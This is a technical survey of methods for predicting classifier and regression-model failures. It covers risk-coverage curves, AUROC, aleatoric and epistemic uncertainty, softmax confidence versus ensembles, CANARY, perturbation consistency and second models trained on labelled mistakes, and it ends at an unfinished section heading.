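# Design properties of methods for predicting model failure and uncertainty

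## What it means to predict where a model fails

Failure prediction means judging, before the true outcome is available, which of a trained model's outputs are likely to be wrong. A hospital that uses a model to read scans could pass the doubtful ones to a radiologist. An engineer who uses a model in place of a slow simulation could run the simulation where the model looks unreliable. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) identifies four research fields whose stated purpose is to catch a classifier's mistakes: misclassification detection, selective classification, out-of-distribution detection and predictive uncertainty quantification. It finds that these fields rarely test their methods in ways that allow comparison between them.

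### Risk and failure

Call the trained model the predictor and write it f. Given an input x it returns f(x), and at some later point the true outcome y may or may not arrive. A loss function ℓ(y, f(x)) puts a number on how bad the answer was. For a classifier the loss might be 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one; for a regression model, which predicts a quantity, it is often the squared difference. The pointwise risk is the predictor's expected loss on a given input:

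R(x) = E[ℓ(Y, f(x)) | X = x]

R(x) is the average loss over all the outcomes that could accompany the input x. With the 0/1 loss, it is the probability that the classifier is wrong at x. Even knowing R(x) exactly would not be enough to predict every failure, since the classifier is right seven times in ten on an input with a risk of 0.3.

In classification, a failure is simply a wrong class. In regression, predictions are nearly always off by some amount, so someone has to choose how large an error counts as a failure. An error of 10,000 on a house price may be harmless to a fund valuing thousands of homes but disastrous for one buyer. *PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Anirudh and colleagues, 2023), which proposes a failure-prediction method for regression, gives this subjectivity as a reason why the problem had received so little study. Its own tests avoid choosing a tolerance by treating the fifth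 of test cases with the largest true risk as the ones a method should catch. This makes it easy to compare methods on one predictor, but the cut-off depends on the predictor, so an excellent model has as many "failures" as a poor one.

### What a method can return

Most methods give each input a confidence score, which ranks predictions from most to least trustworthy. PAGER also sorts inputs into four levels of risk. Other methods describe a subgroup in which the predictor does badly, such as scans of patients under forty from one make of scanner. A method can also return a set of possible answers, so that a doubtful scan gets both "benign" and "malignant". Conformal prediction sets do this, and contain the true answer at a stated rate. Some methods estimate only the predictor's accuracy over a whole unlabelled batch. Such an estimate could alert a hospital to a drop in accuracy from 90%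 to 82% this month, but it would not identify the misread scans.

Confidence scores get most of the attention, and a hypothetical example shows how to judge one. A tumour classifier reads 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong. The 200 images with the lowest confidence scores are flagged for review, and they include 70 of the 100 errors. So 35% of the flagged images are misclassified, compared with an expected 10% if images were flagged at random. The other 800 images go unreviewed and contain the remaining 30 errors, an error rate of 3.75%.

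The hospital can move the threshold. If it flags more images, it should accept fewer errors, but its radiologists will have more to read. Researchers call the share of cases accepted (here 80%) the coverage, and the error rate among them the selective risk. For conformal prediction sets, coverage instead means the share of sets that contain the truth. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against the share accepted. A random score leaves the error rate at 10% however many images it flags. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses random scoring as the baseline in its tests on identifying molecules. A perfect score would bring the error rate to zero by flagging only 100 images.

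AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a worse confidence score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The tumour example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one failure and one success. The order is right in the 70 × 770 = 53,900 pairs where the failure is flagged and the success accepted, and wrong in the 30 × 130 = 3,900 pairs where the reverse happens. In the other 32,200 pairs, both members are on the same side of the threshold, and we cannot tell from the flags alone which has the worse score, so the AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.60 to 0.96.

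*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) points out that AUROC does not measure how accurate the classifier is. If a worse classifier makes 300 errors, and a score again flags 70% of the errors and about 14% of the correct answers, the AUROC can be identical, but the error rate among accepted images rises to about 13%. Jaeger and colleagues add that a method that alters the predictor's training can raise AUROC by causing extra mistakes that are easy to spot.

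One remedy is to average the selective risk over all thresholds, which takes the classifier's accuracy into account. Traub and colleagues object that this average gives too much weight to the predictor's most confident mistakes. They prefer to average the accepted errors as a share of all cases (30 in 1,000, or 3%, in the tumour example). In a comparison using 13 confidence scores, the switch substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets. It seems to matter less in malware classification, where *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the new measure and a variant of the old one. A hospital that already knows how many scans its radiologists can read needs only the error rate at its own threshold. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, reports that rate with 50%,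 70%, 80% and 90% of cases accepted.

### Noise and ignorance

High risk at an input can come from noise in the outcome or from the model's ignorance. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, separate the two by comparing the predictor with the Bayes predictor, the best one possible given the input. Even the Bayes predictor makes errors if identical inputs can have different outcomes. Its risk, A(x), is the noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, R(x) − A(x), is the excess risk, which they use as the measure of ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty. Under squared loss, with an outcome whose true mean is μ(x) and whose variance is σ²(x), the split is

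R(x) = σ²(x) + (f(x) − μ(x))²

If the noise variance is 4 and the prediction is 3 units from the true mean, the risk (expected squared error) is 13. Subtracting the noise leaves 9, the part due to ignorance. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii et al., 2025) extends this subtraction to a family of regression losses that reward a forecaster for reporting the true distribution. The subtraction also applies to language models, though *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it can't be computed directly because the true distribution is unknown. Every method therefore has to estimate the result.

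Total risk matters when deciding which predictions to accept, because a wrong diagnosis is no better for the patient if the cause was an ambiguous scan. Separating risk due to noise from risk due to insufficient training matters more when deciding what to do next, since more training data may reduce the second but not the first.

Noise is irreducible only relative to the predictor's inputs. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce it, as when a blood test separates two patients whose scans look the same. More data also does not always reduce ignorance. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this using an example with two regions. All the training data come from region 0, where outcomes are fair coin flips. In region 1, the outcome equals a hidden bit that has no influence on region 0. Even a million more examples from region 0 would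 not reduce the uncertainty about region 1, but one example from region 1 would eliminate it. Calling uncertainty "reducible" therefore requires specifying where the new data would come from.

A confidence score built only on estimated ignorance can go badly wrong, and one input dimension is enough to show it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, generated outcomes from

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise

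with x between 0 and 1 and a noise standard deviation of x². To the left of x = 0.4 there is hardly any noise, but the curve swings through about seven and a half full cycles. To the right it is smooth and the noise is large. They then trained a deep ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn from the same data with different random starting points, and took disagreement among the members as the estimate of ignorance. On the left the networks failed to recover the swings, and they failed in much the same way. They therefore agreed with one another, and estimated ignorance stayed low exactly where the predictions were wrong. The ensemble's estimate of the noise rose instead, since each network had treated its own errors as scatter in the data.

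The same fault appears beyond this deliberately awkward toy example. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested 17 methods using inputs from 13 real datasets. They generated the outcomes themselves, so they knew the true value of each kind of uncertainty. The rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for ignorance and from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise. All 17 methods tracked the spread of functions compatible with the data better than they tracked a fuller measure that also counts the predictor's own systematic error.

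Wizgall and colleagues also criticize excess risk as a definition. A predictor can be right by luck in a region where it had no data, and its excess risk there is then zero even though nothing in the data could have justified trusting it. They instead average the predictor's risk over all the functions that remain plausible given the training data, which keeps the estimate of ignorance high in such a region. Excess risk is probably the better definition for describing the errors the predictor actually makes, and the averaged risk for describing what someone with only the training data could reasonably expect.

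### Where the input lies

Inputs may resemble the training data, fall in a gap within its range, or lie outside that range. If a model learned from patients aged 20 to 40 and 60 to 80, a patient of 50 is in a gap and a patient of 95 is outside the range. Gaps can be less obvious when there are several features. Thiagarajan and colleagues also count a combination of values as a gap if the training data contain each value but never the combination.

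A model's uncertainty does not always rise enough where training points are sparse, though it is usually expected to rise there (*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, 2026). Lahlou and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a model that returns a curve with a band of uncertainty around it, to points between 0 and 0.5 and between 1.5 and 2. In the gap between those ranges, the true curve ran well outside the band. Sparse data doesn't necessarily mean the model will fail either, since a model can extrapolate correctly.

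A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Jaeger and colleagues sort shifts by how they affect the correct answer. In their example of a classifier that tells apes from bears, a blurred photograph of a bear, or an ape of a breed absent from the training images, still belongs to one of the two classes, and the classifier may well label it correctly. A meerkat belongs to neither class, so any answer is a failure. They complain that much of the work on out-of-distribution detection tests whether a method can recognise unusual inputs, when the stated aim is to recognise wrong answers. These tasks differ whenever the classifier gets an unusual input right or an ordinary one wrong.

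Recognising unusual inputs also involves several tasks, and good results on inputs far from the training data are weak evidence that a method will recognise gaps within it, where the combinations of features are unfamiliar. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on white wines and tested whether estimated ignorance was higher for red ones. Red wines are so chemically different from white that distance from the training data alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers then compared only red and white wines at matched distances, so that mainly the combinations of features differed. The two methods that had been best at estimating ignorance overall fell from about 0.98 to 0.53 and 0.55, close to guessing. An ensemble of neural networks did best, at only 0.67. A classifier trained on examples of both wines still reached 0.95, so the features did contain enough information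 to tell them apart.

### Five properties of a method

In the 2023 version of the PAGER paper, Thiagarajan and colleagues compare their method with four others on five yes-or-no questions. They worded each question so that "yes" is the favorable answer, and only PAGER gets five yeses. The properties behind the questions are still useful for distinguishing methods.

The first property is whether the failure score uses outcome labels, the true values of what the model predicts. A supervised predictor learns from these labels, but a failure score need not use them. Data-SUITE, a method from 2022, checks whether an input's features are consistent with the training data, without using labels. It would therefore give a patient record the same result whether the predictor was estimating blood pressure or length of stay, even if one were much harder to predict.

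Some methods train a second model to assess the predictor's inputs or outputs. DEUP trains one to predict the predictor's loss. This can detect systematic errors that an ensemble's members share, but the second model also has to be trained and maintained, and it can be wrong too. Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods, and a neural-network version of DEUP was one of the two weakest at estimating ignorance.

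Conformal calibration uses held-out scores to set a threshold that guarantees prediction sets contain the truth at a stated rate. It works with almost any score, but does not by itself make the score better at ranking risky cases above safe ones.

A labelled calibration set consists of held-out examples with known outcomes, which a method uses to set thresholds or adjust scores. A method can use outcome labels without needing such a set, because it can reuse the labels in the training data. The PAGER comparison lists Data-SUITE as ignoring outcome labels but needing a labelled calibration set, which is a little puzzling because the accompanying text describes only a model trained on calibration inputs.

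Model support covers which kinds of predictor a method works with and what access to them it needs. PAGER gets a "yes" for supporting all models, and it works with any neural-network design, but it requires training the predictor, or at least its final part, in a special way. A hospital that rents a classifier over the internet and sees only its answers cannot do this training.

The first property, whether a method uses "target labels", is easy to misread because "target" has more than one meaning. Thiagarajan and colleagues use it for the outcome being predicted. In work on distribution shift, it usually means the population where the model is used, as opposed to the "source" population that supplied its training data. A method that needs "no target labels" might therefore use no outcomes at all, or it might rely on thousands of outcomes from one hospital and none from the hospital where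 the model is used. (*When should we trust the annotation?* also uses "target risk" for the error rate a user is willing to accept.) The terms "outcome label" and "deployment population" distinguish the two main senses.

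## Reading the model's own confidence

Most classifiers report a probability for every class as well as a final answer. The simplest way to predict their failures is to flag the inputs on which those probabilities are least decisive. This requires no second model and no outcome labels beyond those used to train the classifier. Two large comparisons from 2022 support the view that a classifier's own probabilities are usually enough and that more elaborate methods seldom beat them consistently. Work from 2026 shows problems with that view.

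### Three scores from one output

A neural-network classifier first computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a network sorts breast scans into benign, malignant and normal, and gives scan A the logits 4.09, 3.66 and 0. Their exponentials are about 59.7, 38.9 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The network classifies the scan as benign.

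For scan A, the maximum softmax probability is the probability of the top class, 0.60. The top-two margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities, 0.60 − 0.39 = 0.21. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how widely the probability is spread, so high entropy means low confidence. Scan A's entropy is 0.306 + 0.367 + 0.046, or about 0.72. It would be 0 if one class had all the probability and about 1.10 if the three classes shared it equally.

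These scores can disagree. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) compares this output, from scan A, with (0.55, 0.23, 0.22), from scan B. Scan B has a lower maximum softmax probability and a higher entropy (1.00), but a larger margin (0.32). A radiologist with time for only one of the two scans would review B if guided by entropy or maximum softmax probability, but A if guided by the margin. Establishing which score works best for a given network can take a lot of labelled data. In one of the paper's tests, it took about 6,700 labels from a pool of 10,000 images to prove that one of the three scores beat both of the others.

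In theory, no score ranks a model's answers better than maximum softmax probability when that probability equals the true chance of a correct answer on each individual input (*Knowing When to Answer*, 2026). Real networks rarely meet this condition and are often overconfident, but overconfidence does not necessarily harm the ranking. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) simulate two models that give identical answers. One reports its true chance p of being right, and the other reports 0.9 + 0.1p, so its confidence never falls below 90%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.02 for the well-calibrated model and 0.45 for the overconfident one. Both have an AUROC of 0.82 because they put the cases in the same order.

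Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides all the logits by a constant. Strictly, it is sure to preserve the ranking of inputs by confidence only when there are two classes, though *Knowing When to Answer* and Bernhardt and colleagues both treat the ranking as unchanged. For example, dividing the logits by 0.5 raises the top probability of scan A to 0.70 and that of scan B to 0.75, which reverses their order. In practice the effect seems to be tiny. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured an average AUROC of 0.876 with and without temperature scaling, over 16 combinations of network and dataset.

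To catch more failures, then, a method has to reorder the cases. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a score falls short of a perfect ranking. In the tumour example from the previous section, the 80% of images that the score accepted had an error rate of 3.75%. A perfect ranking would have accepted no errors, so the gap in accuracy is 3.75 percentage points. A better score could not necessarily close all of it. The part that depends on the ordering is

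ranking error = E[R(X) | accepted by the score] − E[R(X) | the 80% of inputs with the lowest risk]

where R(X) is the pointwise risk. The part due to noise in the outcomes remains whatever score we use.

### Getting more than one answer

A single output comes from one set of trained weights, and a slightly different training run might have given a different answer. Ensembles, introduced in the previous section, test for this. A classification ensemble averages its members' probabilities for each class and uses the highest average as the confidence score.

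Averaging the outputs of an ensemble hides disagreement between its members. If two networks give one scan probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being benign rather than malignant, and both give another scan 0.6, the average is 0.6 for both scans. Mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged output minus the average entropy of the separate outputs, distinguishes the two cases. It is about 0.2 for the first scan and 0 for the second. The ensemble does not include a second model in the sense used here, because all its members learn the original task rather than learning to judge each other.

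Dropout offers an imitation that takes less computation. During training, it switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, and normally all units stay on after training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at test time, runs the same input many times and averages the results. Two related methods, the Laplace approximation and SWAG, sample new weights from a bell-shaped distribution around the trained ones. Test-time augmentation keeps the weights fixed and averages the predictions for slightly altered copies of the input, such as a mirrored image.

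We can ask a language model the same question repeatedly while it chooses its words partly at random. If ten answers to a multiple-choice question include seven for B, two for A and one for D, 30% disagree with the majority. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, which here is 0.80. Repeated sampling works even when the model's provider does not reveal its probabilities.

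All these methods can detect instability, but a mistake that every run repeats will look safe, as it did in the toy problem from the previous section.

### The case for softmax

Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores from all four of the research fields they had criticised for working separately. They used six image datasets, including wildlife photographs, tumour tissue, house numbers, and the small everyday pictures in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested the scores on ordinary test images, unfamiliar varieties of known classes, images with 15 kinds of corruption at five intensities, and entirely new classes. They tested 12 scores on convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, and nine on a vision transformer, a newer design.

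Three of the methods were presented as better than softmax at their particular task. ConfidNet trains an extra network to estimate the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. Deep Gamblers lets the classifier reserve some probability during training instead of assigning it all to the classes, and a method by DeVries and Taylor trains the classifier to output a separate confidence score. The table shows the convolutional networks' error rate among accepted cases, in percent, averaged over all thresholds. Lower is better.

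| Confidence score | Wildlife photographs | Tumour tissue | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-10 classifier shown house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 6.2 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 42.9 |
| The same, averaged over dropout runs | 5.3 | 0.7 | 8.1 | 43.8 |
| Largest logit | 9.0 | 1.0 | 9.4 | 42.1 |
| ConfidNet | 14.3 | 0.5 | 8.9 | 42.7 |
| Deep Gamblers | 10.1 | 0.4 | 8.9 | 42.2 |
| DeVries and Taylor | 9.6 | 3.4 | 9.8 | 42.0 |

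Some specialised methods beat plain softmax on particular datasets. ConfidNet's figure is half that of softmax on tumour tissue, where lower is better, but more than double on wildlife photographs. Across the whole study, either plain softmax or softmax averaged over dropout samples was best or close to best on all the ordinary test sets and on every kind of shift except new classes. Methods designed to recognise unusual inputs did better on new classes, but mostly when these were very different from the training images.

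Dropout doesn't always help either. For tumour tissue under a shift, averaging the vision transformer over 50 dropout runs raised the figure from 6% to 30%, where lower is better. This measure combines the classifier's accuracy with the quality of its ranking, so the ranking alone may not be to blame. Separating kinds of uncertainty didn't help either. Mutual information is supposed to measure uncertainty that comes from what the model hasn't learned, so it should do well on new classes. But when a CIFAR-10 classifier was given images of house numbers, mutual information did worse (45.3%) than a dropout score meant to measure noise (42.9%).

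Jaeger and colleagues also found that a rounding error may have led other researchers to underrate softmax. Computers usually store these probabilities in 32 bits, which can't represent any number between about 0.99999994 and 1. Once the top logit leads by roughly 17, the probability rounds to exactly 1, and all such predictions tie. This happened to 82% of the vision transformer's predictions on CIFAR-10. Switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95, a larger gain than many new methods offer.

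The other benchmark, by Bernhardt and colleagues, is narrower and closer to the hospital example. It covers nine scores on six medical datasets: CT slices of organs, colon tissue, kidney cells, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and photographs of the retina. The test images came from the same datasets as the training images, though the colon tissue test images came from different clinical centres. Bernhardt and colleagues trained most of the networks five times and used dropout in training all of them, so that a method would not look better merely because its network had learned differently. No score consistently beat softmax. Repeating most of the comparison with two other network designs gave the same result.

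Ensembles were a partial exception because they raised the classifier's accuracy from 90.2% to 92.1% on organs and from 66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells. They did not consistently get better at ranking their remaining errors below their correct answers, but a hospital might still want an ensemble because it makes fewer mistakes.

The agreement between the two benchmarks is fairly convincing because Jaeger and colleagues used a measure that rewards accuracy, while Bernhardt and colleagues used AUROC, which doesn't. However, the benchmarks tested several of the same methods, and both covered only image classifiers.

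Other results are less favourable to plain softmax. *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* (2022) found that ensembles were the best at spotting errors in cancer detection, with test-time augmentation about halfway between them and the softmax baseline. Dropout sampling did worse than the baseline. In 2026, Steinmetz and colleagues used their toolkit *FailCatcher* to compare softmax, ensembles, dropout, test-time augmentation and other scores on medical images under distribution shift. According to Kalita and Singh, this benchmark found that no score, including softmax, dominated across settings. That fits the earlier finding that nothing reliably beats softmax.

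A method can be hard to beat and still miss many errors. In the Bernhardt benchmark, AUROC exceeded 0.75 on every dataset, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But on most of the datasets, a hospital that accepted false alarms on 20% of the correct predictions would still miss a large share of the errors.

### When the model is weak

*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of estimating uncertainty in 12 vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The methods used probabilities, agreement between answers, or both. Each model answered 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, 210 for each of eight types of imaging, and answered every question ten times.

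The probability of the chosen option, the closest equivalent to maximum softmax probability, was usually the best way to rank answers. It was among the top methods for 11 of the 12 models and needs only one answer. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model, it reached an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for agreement among ten answers.

But 0.72 was the highest score in the study. The same method fell to 0.55 for MedGemma-27B, a model built for medicine, and to 0.49 for Molmo-7B, which is no better than guessing. A good ranking did not guarantee realistic confidence either. With the smaller MedGemma model, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged 56 percentage points.

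Uncertainty estimates for Qwen2.5-VL-72B were least useful on the types of image where the model most needed checking. The model was most accurate on MRI scans, at 69%, and its uncertainty estimates were also best there. Its accuracy was only 34% on endoscopy images and 32% on tissue slides, and no method had an AUROC clearly above 0.60 on either. A flagged answer about a tissue slide would be only slightly more likely to be wrong than one picked at random.

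A plausible reason is that the answer and the confidence both depend on the same learned features. If those features do little to distinguish two diseases, the probabilities will be a poor guide to which answers are right. Kalita and Singh's results for ordinary image classifiers show the same pattern. Their convolutional networks averaged roughly 95%, 92%, 86% and 63% accuracy on four datasets, and the AUROC of softmax fell in the same order, from 0.95 to 0.89, 0.88 and 0.78.

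Higher accuracy doesn't always come with more useful confidence scores, though. For Molmo-7B, one of the vision-language models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC across image types was about −0.5 when confidence was measured by the probability of its chosen option. In the 2022 pathology study, error detection improved as accuracy fell. Accuracy fell there because the researchers required a higher probability before calling a sample cancerous, which may have created extra mistakes that were easy to spot. The vision-language models are also no longer current. More accurate ones might well have more useful confidence scores, but we'd need to test them.

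Fazla and colleagues then replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model. Uncertainty hardly rose, and in some cases fell. The models mostly chose a wrong answer with about as much confidence as before.

The probability the model gave its original choice helped predict which correct answers would change. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, it separated answers that would turn wrong from those that would stay correct with an AUROC of 0.80 when the researchers added the "none" option and left the correct answer in place. The AUROC dropped to 0.65 when they removed the correct answer, so a hospital could not rely on this probability to notice that a question has no right answer on the list.

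### Features that barely affect the probabilities

An image classifier summarises an image as a list of numbers, its features, just before it computes its logits. Shin and Kim (2026) argue in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that softmax confidence misses most of the variation in these features. The vision transformer they study has 768 features. For any image, the maximum softmax probability changes fastest along one direction in this 768-dimensional space. A small step in any of the 767 directions at right angles to it leaves the probability almost unchanged. An image could therefore have very unusual features and still receive the same confidence as a typical one.

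This argument applies equally to any single number that varies smoothly with the features, including the score that Shin and Kim propose. It also doesn't show that the neglected directions contain anything useful about errors, which Shin and Kim acknowledge is an empirical question.

Their method, CANARY, looks for that information without training another model. It first finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and removes them. In the remaining 256 directions, it measures the distance from a new image to its 100th-nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class. It then converts both this distance and the softmax score into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images as the reference. The final score is

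S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

where s_m is the percentile for softmax confidence, s_r is the percentile for how typical the remaining features are, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Take w = 0.9. An image with s_m = 0.40 but very odd features, s_r = 0.02, scores −1.22. An image with slightly lower confidence, s_m = 0.35, and ordinary features, s_r = 0.50, scores −1.01 and so ranks as safer.

Shin and Kim tested five networks, each on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. In 75 of these versions, the images were artificially corrupted. Of the other two, one contained photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers, and the other contained drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. Measured by selective risk averaged over all thresholds and corrected for accuracy, CANARY matched or improved on softmax in 382 of the 385 tests.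 Measured by AUROC, it did so in 379, and the worst loss was 0.0002.

The gains were also small. Average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on the vision transformer, where softmax was already good, and from 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4, where it was weakest. To check that the networks' designs did not cause this difference in gains, Shin and Kim compared two versions of the same vision transformer that differed only in their final training. The version with the poorer softmax ranking gained about five times as much across the shifts. On ObjectNet, a separate set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions, it gained about one percentage point of AUROC, while the other version gained almost nothing.

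CANARY partly answers the complaint that confidence is weakest where it matters most, because it adds most where confidence is poor. But a score close to guessing would still be poor after a gain of 0.01. The method also can't catch an image that looks entirely typical of the wrong class. It needs labelled validation images to set w and to identify correct predictions, so it loses some of the original advantage of needing no further labels.

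The same experiments are also recent evidence for softmax. On the vision transformer, the other 18 alternatives all had a lower average AUROC than plain softmax, and several were close to 0.5. On clean images, *ShiftGuard* found no benefit from adding a measure of distance between features. A small adjustment to softmax for unusual features seems worthwhile, mainly under distribution shift.

### Testing whether a prediction is stable

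A diagnosis seems less trustworthy if rotating the scan by two degrees changes it. Kalita and Singh tested this idea with six mild edits: a small rotation, more brightness, more contrast, slight noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score is the average of the share of edits that leave the predicted class unchanged and 1 minus the average change in confidence. If five of the six edits keep the class and confidence changes by 0.06 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.94) / 2, or about 0.89.

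Across 201 evaluations on clean images, the stability score was worse than softmax on average in every model family. For convolutional networks with a newly trained final layer, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax. For 14 networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10, it was 0.904, compared with 0.920. Adding stability to a model that already used softmax and the margin made practically no difference.

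The explanation starts with what it takes to change a prediction. Let γ be the lead of the top logit over the runner-up. An edit can change the answer only if the fall in the top logit plus the rise in a rival's is at least γ. If Δ is the vector of changes in all the logits, it follows that

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖

The lead γ is 0.43 for scan A and 0.87 for scan B, so an edit must move the logits by at least 0.30 and 0.62, respectively, to change the answer. A prediction with a small lead is therefore easier to overturn, but we already knew the lead from the clean output.

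Perturbing the image can add information only if right and wrong predictions with the same clean logits tend to move by different amounts. Kalita and Singh grouped images with similar leads and tested whether the size of the movement identified the errors. The AUROC was 0.515, barely above guessing. So on clean images, an edit mostly changes the predictions that already looked doubtful.

The consistency score does better than the margin when something has corrupted the clean output itself. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the networks' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the consistency score beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blur was the most useful edit, reaching 0.878 on its own, compared with 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes afterwards probably depended on the noise.

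This is harder to exploit in practice. When Kalita and Singh combined consistency with confidence using labelled examples of the same kind of noise, AUROC rose by 0.13. The gain fell to 0.067 with labelled examples of other kinds of noise, and almost disappeared with only clean images or corruptions other than noise. Someone who doesn't yet know what the shift will look like can expect little benefit.

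Confidence is also misleading under deliberate attack. An attacker can make a classifier confidently wrong by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. Against one weak but standard attack, the consistency score separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83. Softmax confidence scored 0.37 because it tended to be higher on the attacked images. An attacker who knows about the consistency score can aim for a stable wrong answer. In a slightly stronger attack, doing so lowered the detection AUROC to 0.09, but it also cut the share of attacks that changed the prediction from 98% to 6%.

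Some wrong predictions are stable even when no one has attacked the model. Kalita and Singh trained networks on retinal scans of which only 8% showed drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, and tested them on a set where 25% did. One network recognised 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers. Adjusting all the networks for the new proportions raised the average share of drusen cases recognised from 14% to 53%. Counting errors by disease is a much better way to find this problem than checking individual predictions.

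Averaging a model's predictions over altered copies of an image looks more promising than measuring how much those predictions disagree. For the 14 CIFAR-10 networks, test-time augmentation with mirrored and slightly shifted images reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for softmax. On a separate group of 13 models, it only matched softmax.

### How much of the view survives

Softmax is still the right starting point for a classifier. It takes almost no extra computation, and on inputs like the training data, none of these studies found a method that was better in every setting. Ensembles and test-time averaging, the most credible improvements on clean images, still use only predictions for the original task. A new method probably isn't worth its extra complexity unless it has beaten softmax computed without the rounding error.

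The stronger claim that the predictor's own outputs are usually enough seems too optimistic. Whether they are enough depends on how good the predictor is and what the user needs. An AUROC of 0.95 may let a hospital accept most scans with few errors, while 0.60 would make the same procedure close to useless. The hospital can use softmax to rank the scans without new labels, but it needs some labels to estimate the AUROC.

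Almost all the evidence also comes from classification. A regression network trained to minimise squared error typically returns one number, with no class probabilities to read. Ensembles and dropout can still produce several answers to compare, but those answers can be similar and wrong.

Even for classifiers, if a correct prediction and a mistake come with exactly the same probabilities, no formula based only on those probabilities can tell them apart. Distinguishing them requires other information, and the most direct source is a record of the predictor's past mistakes.

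## Training a second model on labelled mistakes

Mistakes often follow patterns. A classifier might misread many scans from one make of scanner, or confuse two tumour types that look alike in older patients. Someone with enough labelled examples of these mistakes can train a second model to recognise the circumstances in which they occur and flag new cases where they are likely.

Basware, a Finnish software company, extracts fields such as the tax and the total from invoices using six neural networks, each of which marks where it locates a field. Invoices with high confidence go through automatically, and people check the rest. In *Failure Prediction in 2D Document Information Extraction with Calibrated Confidence Scores*, Kivimäki, Lebedev and Nurminen (2023) left the six networks unchanged and built a second model using about 240,000 single-page invoices with known correct values. Small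 networks compared the six sets of marks, and a decision-tree model combined the results to predict whether all five of the most important fields were right. AUROC rose from 0.795 with the old confidence score to 0.911. The share of invoices the company could process automatically rose from 65.6% to 73.2%, with no increase in the error rate.

The old score also came from the six networks' marks, so much of the gain probably came from learning which patterns in the marks tend to accompany mistakes, which requires labels.

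### When there is something to learn

A classifier's probability already implies an estimate of its loss. If a scan has a 0.8 chance of being malignant, the expected squared loss from predicting 0.8 is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) examines when a second model can improve on this estimate.

Suppose a classifier predicts 0.8 for equal numbers of scans from scanners A and B, and 80% of these scans are malignant, but the share is 95% for A and 65% for B. The average squared loss is then 0.07 for A and 0.25 for B. A second model that knows which scanner was used can learn both figures, while the classifier's own estimate of its loss is 0.16 for each of these scans.

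The same knowledge would also improve the classifier, which should have predicted 0.95 for A and 0.65 for B. Gollakota and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no outcomes, a second model can do much better than the classifier's own estimate only if the classifier's probabilities are wrong for some group that the second model can identify. In their experiments, second models gained more when these group errors were larger. A prediction of exactly 0.5 is an exception because the squared loss is 0.25 whatever the outcome, so a second model cannot improve on the classifier's estimate. Rabanser and Papernot use the same result to relate a classifier's ranking error to how well it can forecast its own mistakes.

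A second model that predicts a classifier's mistakes very well is a sign that the classifier itself could be improved. But a hospital that bought its classifier may be unable to retrain it, and may have information the developers lacked, such as each patient's history. The second model can then use that information to predict mistakes, even if the classifier makes full use of the scans.

### How DEUP works

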